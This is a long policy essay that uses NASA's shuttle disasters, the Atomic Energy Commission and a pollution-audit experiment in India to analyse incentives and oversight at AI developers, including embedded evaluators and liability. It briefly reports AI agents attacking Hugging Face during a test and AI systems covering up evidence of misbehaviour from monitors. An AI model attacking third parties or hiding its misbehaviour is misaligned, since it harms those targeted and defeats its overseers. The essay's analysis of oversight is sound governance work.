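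The flight schedule added pressure. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, NASA originally planned up to 60 flights a year and had cut this to 24 before the accident. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment, but NASA planned 15 for 1986. Some contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising "routine and economical" flights, so each delay made the programme look less successful.

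NASA also had paying customers. When one satellite owner asked to fly later, NASA had to change the payloads of four flights. It could have charged penalties for such requests but never did. An ordinary launch company would probably have charged for the disruption, and might have had a less crowded schedule as a result. But its customers could also have pressured it to launch on time.

The profit motive was also present in the shuttle programme. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. A government AI laboratory would still buy chips, and perhaps models, from companies that wanted its next contract.

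### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she thought NASA's managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she changed her mind after reading about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts. She found that the controversial decisions had followed NASA's own procedures. Even waiving a launch constraint was a formal step with its own paperwork and engineering review, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains.

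In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called what happened at NASA the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated small departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing terrible follows. After each damaged seal, the engineers studied the evidence, made changes and judged the remaining risk acceptable. They then compared the next flight with the last one instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage. As a result, a series of decisions that each looked reasonable moved the standard a long way.

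People took more reassurance from the shuttle's past success than they should have. Challenger was destroyed on the programme's 25th flight. Even if the joints had a 4 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight (an invented figure), there would be about a 38 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss.

Vaughan's account does not clear NASA of every charge of rule-breaking. The Commission found that a written procedure required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, and that Marshall had not done so. It also found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents and that people disagreed about which applied. Vaughan's account of the waivers is therefore convincing, but her account of Marshall's failure to report them is less so. Her main point holds, because a clearer reporting rule would have helped only if the people at Marshall had still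 seen the damage as alarming.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, whose staff kept testing after several warnings before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Vaughan had 5,000 pages of evidence about Challenger, but outsiders have much less about OpenAI's decision to continue.

### What NASA had not fixed by 2003

The Rogers Commission wanted an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created a headquarters office in July 1986, but its head never received that authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the projects they were checking, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it.

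Several groups reviewed the safety of NASA's shuttle programme, but none could make the agency act on their findings. In 1996 NASA began moving shuttle operations to a single contractor and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. An outside advisory panel reviewed the change that year and found no unacceptable risk. In 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risk. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety body with the power to halt a mission.

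On January 16, 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as something to repair after landing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain any despite three separate requests. They wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without seeing the damage. As before the Challenger disaster, the people who feared a danger had to prove it. Columbia broke apart on February 1 as it returned to Earth.

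The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the engineers were capable and well led, but their charter was "fuzzy" and they had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. NASA was also trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date, a requirement the Board called artificial. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told PBS that the programme had reorganised itself over the years around cost and schedule.

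Some of the responsibility lay outside NASA. Analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* blamed Congress and the White House for underfunding the shuttle programme. Politicians could claim credit for an ambitious schedule without funding the programme well enough to meet it safely, and unlike investors who underfund a company, they didn't lose their own money if it failed.

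### After Columbia

The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. One called for an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. The Board did not trust renewed vigilance to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

NASA set up a new engineering and safety centre and gave engineers outside the programme more authority over technical requirements. In 2005 an outside task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three concerned the hardest technical problems, including stopping the tank from shedding debris. Seven members also said they still saw weaknesses in NASA's leadership. The next shuttle to fly, Discovery, lost a large piece of foam from its tank that July, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year.

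Before the following flight, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching because of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely. Unlike before Challenger, the objection had reached the person with the authority to act on it, but the safety officer still could not stop a launch that the administrator wanted.

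NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing another crew. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a 68 per cent chance of the same result without any improvement.

### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they checked, but they had a clear job, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two conflicting ones. From 1954, Congress expected the AEC both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry. A strict licensing decision could therefore help the agency protect the public but hinder its efforts to promote the industry.

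In the mid-1960s the AEC revised its estimate of the harm a severe reactor accident could do. The new figures ran to tens of thousands of deaths, much worse than those it had published in 1957, and it did not release them until 1973. It also gave control of much of its safety research to the division that developed reactors. At its long public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence behind its rules.

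Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to a separate agency. The split created a regulator that could close a reactor without undermining its own programme, though it did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

An agency told both to build the world's most advanced AI and to decide whether it was safe would have much the same conflict as the AEC. The conflict would be worse if the agency had to beat a foreign rival, because every month of testing would set back its main purpose.

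### Proposals for public control of AI

Calls for a government AI project have often focused on winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing for advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) describes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and argues that such comparisons are misleading policymakers. She thinks the government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

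More recent proposals focus more on who controls the technology. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the country can't leave it to oligarchs. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, takes the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent for public control of computing power, electricity and data. The Authority's record on environmental damage makes it a weaker precedent for safety. Kim also describes a milder idea, a "golden share" that would let the government veto company decisions that threatened public safety.

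Other proposals would leave the companies in private hands but direct their work. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that the president negotiate an agreement under which each developer would devote at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serving users instead of improving its own models. Outside evaluators already placed in the companies would check compliance. This could slow work on self-improving AI, which the article describes as the most dangerous kind. But the article also proposes that the president aim the government's scientific AI programme at curing cancer before his term ends. That political deadline could put researchers under the same sort of pressure as NASA's launch schedule did.

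### Would a state project have better reasons to be careful?

The best safety argument for a single project is that it would end the race among American companies. Suppose, in an invented example, that the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest foreign one. It can spend two months on extra testing before it loses its lead. If the government merged the American developers, the combined project could spend nine. It would also have no share price to protect, and its staff would own no stock that rose in value with an early release.

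But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states might see a national project as a threat and respond by racing, with less care for safety. If they cut the merged project's lead from nine months to one, it would have less time for testing than the private company had. The paper presents a partnership between the United States and its allies as the better option, with the largest training runs in one computing cluster and several decision-makers. Several governments would find it harder to misuse the system secretly, but might also find it harder to agree to stop.

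A mistake also does more harm when one developer has a monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safeguards for a government project, and warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement. If the project bought most of the necessary computing power, it could in effect stop anyone else from training frontier models. That would block reckless competitors, but it would also block any more careful rival whose safety record could be compared with the project's.

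The government would also have to find the expertise. It started the atomic bomb project and understood the science, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes, but private companies have led AI development. A public project would have to hire their staff or contract the work out. NASA contracted out much of its shuttle work in the 1990s, lost experienced engineers and came to rely on the contractor to find problems.

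In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that every technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or some other public good. That is a reason for scepticism about such calls, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. Few people, for example, would have preferred private companies to compete in making atomic bombs.

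Secrecy is a more serious objection. The Rogers Commission questioned NASA's managers in public, and years later Vaughan used its records to challenge its conclusions. A project that the government treated as a military secret would probably give outsiders much less information. Its engineers might risk prison if they took their concerns to a journalist, and the officials they could tell might want the project to succeed as much as its managers did.

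Outside enforcement would also be weaker against a federal AI developer. California can sue OpenAI, but a state generally can't regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent. Congress could hold hearings or cut the agency's budget, as it could with NASA, but neither would help much the night before a release if the people in charge had not passed on a safety warning.

Government control might also concentrate power further. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies, who can release dangerous models largely on their own authority, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Nationalisation could transfer the decision to release such models from company heads to the president. A golden share would avoid some of this, because officials could block a release without running the project or having to meet a launch date. They would still have to know enough to use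 the veto, and be willing to block a product that the armed forces wanted or that brought in a lot of tax.

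## Governance designs meant to correct these incentives

NASA had several safety offices, but the people in them usually lacked either the information to spot a danger or the power to stop a launch. Governance proposals for AI developers try to supply both. Some would change who makes decisions inside a company and how the company pays them. Others would bring in outside evaluators or make the company pay for the harm it causes.

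### A board with its own staff and lawyers

A part-time director usually learns about a new model from the managers who want to release it. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, recalls that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had set up separate entities to cover its losses if its share price fell, but funded them almost entirely with its own shares. The directors apparently didn't know this, though asking how the arrangement would work in a crisis would have shown them that it couldn't.

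Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, expects AI to make this problem worse because independent directors are mostly older people who no longer manage companies and have not used the technology at work. He wants boards to assign the company's main business risk to a specialised committee, and he wants directors to see for themselves how the company's AI systems work.

Even an expert committee needs staff to read test results between meetings. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release but has no visible staff. Not For Private Gain has also asked the company to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. If the committee and the company disagreed about whether a decision was a safety matter, a lawyer who worked for the company would be working for the side that preferred a narrower definition of safety.

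Better advice would not stop guardians from misusing their power. Fried and Reiter expect future companies to follow Anthropic and let a large majority of investors dismiss them. But investors could also dismiss guardians who had good reasons to delay a lucrative release. A waiting period of several months before dismissal would help, because the guardians could hold back the release in the meantime.

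### Pay that does not depend on the release date

Executives who own shares gain when an early release raises the share price. A common remedy is to make them keep their shares for years and forfeit them if something goes wrong. Bank regulators imposed similar rules on senior bankers' bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis.

Requiring executives to hold their shares for years works less well for rare disasters. Suppose an executive owns $20 million of shares, and releasing a model three months early would raise their value by 2 per cent, or $400,000, but add a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident within five years. (The figures are invented.) If she can sell her shares immediately, the accident costs her nothing. If she must hold them for five years and would forfeit them all after an accident, her expected loss is about $200,000, so she still gains by releasing early.

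A board could instead stop rewarding speed, for instance by paying a fixed salary to the people who approve releases. This follows from the economic models of pay, but no leading AI developer appears to have announced such a scheme. Some executives might leave for competitors, and the scheme would do little to change the incentives of founders who already own large stakes.

### Staff who report a danger

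California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to managers or the authorities, but it does not cover conversations with outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

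Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even a justified dismissal can silence other employees, because they see that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to evaluators but don't see the evidence against those colleagues. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones.

Developers have secrets worth protecting, and Strine concedes that employees who raise concerns are not always right. A company could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance whom staff may talk to and what they may share. These rules would protect staff better if a regulator, rather than the employer, decided whether someone had broken them.

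### Deciding in advance who can stop a test

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". People who have to justify a halt will usually wait for proof, as NASA's managers did. A rule could instead let anyone running a test suspend it for 48 hours and require someone outside the team to approve the restart.

Most suspensions would probably be unnecessary, but they could still be worthwhile. If each costs $2 million and one alarm in 50 is real, the company spends $100 million to prevent one accident, which is worth it if the accident would have cost $300 million. These figures are again invented.

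A company can rewrite such a rule when it becomes expensive to follow, as the leading developers did with their promises to pause. The rule also works only if staff can see what the models are doing. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

### Evaluators inside the labs

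A developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do and can choose what to disclose. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to reduce this advantage by giving independent evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted material.

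Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic itself requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a valuable business relationship to protect.

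On November 16, OpenAI announced much narrower agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for models that covertly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before publishing what staff say |
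| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR, in a report carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes contacting the team risky for anyone afraid of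 being fired.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research also won permission to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers should therefore at least learn which questions Apollo couldn't answer. But thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and its failure to follow them was the one that mattered most in July.

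*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that hackers could exploit, but a company could also use it to hold back an embarrassing finding until after a release or a share sale.

Evaluators can be frank about a company that has invited them in. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities. There is no comparable record yet of embedded evaluators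 stopping a release or preventing an accident.

Access also can't make up for tests that predict poorly. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the specific settings researchers test. METR's first investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a more basic problem. Its team spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

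### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. State rules required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

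The researchers worked with the regulator over two years and included 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they matched auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

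Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come merely from recruiting more honest people.

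The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. This shows that better auditing can reduce harm as well as improve reporting. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the main comparison does not show how much each one contributed.

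| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool | Donors for METR; Anthropic for Accenture |
| Who rechecked the work? | Nobody routinely | A second team | Nobody routinely |

METR comes closest to the experiment's pay arrangement. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. But METR still needs developers to invite it back, so it has some reason to avoid a damaging fight over one model if it wants access to the next.

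A regulator could copy more of the experiment by charging developers a levy and assigning evaluators itself. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $40 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. Random assignment would be harder because few groups have the skills, and a developer would have to trust each of them with its secrets. Rechecking the results would be harder still, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit.

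### Required audits and a voluntary accord

California dropped mandatory outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits, which would prevent a developer from inviting auditors only when it expected a favorable result. But if the developer still chose and paid the auditor, the law would share the main weakness of Gujarat's old audit system.

Two California bills address who certifies and audits AI. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and victims might have lost compensation if the certifier made a mistake. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have created a state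 register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could expose a dishonest auditor after several complaints, but would not stop a developer from hiring a friendly one.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed a White House accord, promising to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Some signatories have no public-benefit charter and might not have made these promises on their own. But the accord is voluntary and leaves the auditor's access, pay and right to publish up to the companies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, even though they fall short of what Altman had promised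 less than three weeks before the signing.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to act on the dangers an audit reveals. Strine would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if the victim cannot prove it was careless. Later, the law could allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. If a subsidiary could not pay, he would hold its owners liable, including individual investors if necessary, so that a company could not avoid liability by moving its risky work into a shell company.

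He also disputes the usual description of stockholders as residual claimants, who are paid only after a company meets its other obligations. Tobacco and asbestos companies paid profits to investors for years, and investors often keep such gains even when a company never fully compensates its victims. AI investors could likewise collect profits long before a disaster.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for part of the expected damage in advance. The first section's hypothetical company was worth $100 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its stockholders would pay at most $500 million for a safeguard that halved the risk. If the law required the company to carry $1 trillion of cover, a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss would be $10 billion, and the safeguard would cut it to $5 billion. The company would then pay up to $5.5 billion for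 the safeguard, eleven times as much as before but still far below the safeguard's $50 billion value to society.

An insurer would have to be willing to sell the policy, notice the safeguard, and judge its effect. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic incident could be too costly to insure. American nuclear law deals with this problem partly through a shared fund. Reactor owners buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all have to pay into the fund, so each owner has a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. A similar fund could give AI developers a financial reason to object to a rival's reckless release. But nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, which leaves the public exposed to the largest losses.

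### Regulators or guardians?

Strine thinks outside regulation must be the main way to correct these incentives. He compares competing companies to football teams with a poor referee, where by the second half even the cleanest players commit fouls to survive. In his view, a well-meaning board cannot resist competitive pressure for long. He also wants limits on corporate political spending, because companies would otherwise use their money to weaken the rules. Finally, he wants international cooperation, because a dangerous model can do harm far from where its developer is based.

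The main argument for guardians inside the company is that they can act sooner than a government and know more about what is happening. OpenAI's staff noticed the first warning sign in May, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. No legislature could have passed a law in that time, and an agency would have needed somebody at OpenAI to tell it what was happening. The federal government is also in no hurry to regulate, since President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Until that changes, directors and staff may be the only people able to stop a dangerous test.

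Strine's account of competition fits what has happened to developers' voluntary promises, although he argues from history and does not test AI regulation. The case for guardians is right that insiders learn of a danger first, but OpenAI's insiders had the warnings and carried on. A legal duty could help insiders act in time, because an engineer who wants to stop a test is in a much stronger position if she can tell her manager that the law requires it. Regulators would also learn more from evaluators already inside the company, provided that the company could not choose or dismiss them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work for the government inside large banks, and acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

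| Distortion | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directors depend on managers for information | A separate board with its own staff and lawyers | Weak: past failures show the need, but not that the remedy works |
| Early release makes decision-makers richer | Pay that does not depend on the release date | Good theory, but no test at an AI developer |
| Staff fear punishment for speaking up | Protected channels, including to evaluators | Weak: individual cases only |
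| People must prove a danger before stopping work | Advance rules on who can halt a model or test | Moderate for the problem, from NASA's accidents; weak for the remedy |
| Developers choose what outsiders learn | Embedded evaluators | Early: they have published criticism and found flaws, but not demonstrably prevented harm |
| Auditors depend on the companies they check | Random assignment, central payment and rechecking | Strong for factory pollution; untested for AI |
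| Developers can avoid or limit audits | Annual audits required by law | Uncertain: much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Competing developers make different promises | A voluntary accord | Weak: its terms are loose and it is only months old |
| Other people bear the losses | Liability and compulsory insurance | Good theory for ordinary harm; weaker for catastrophes |
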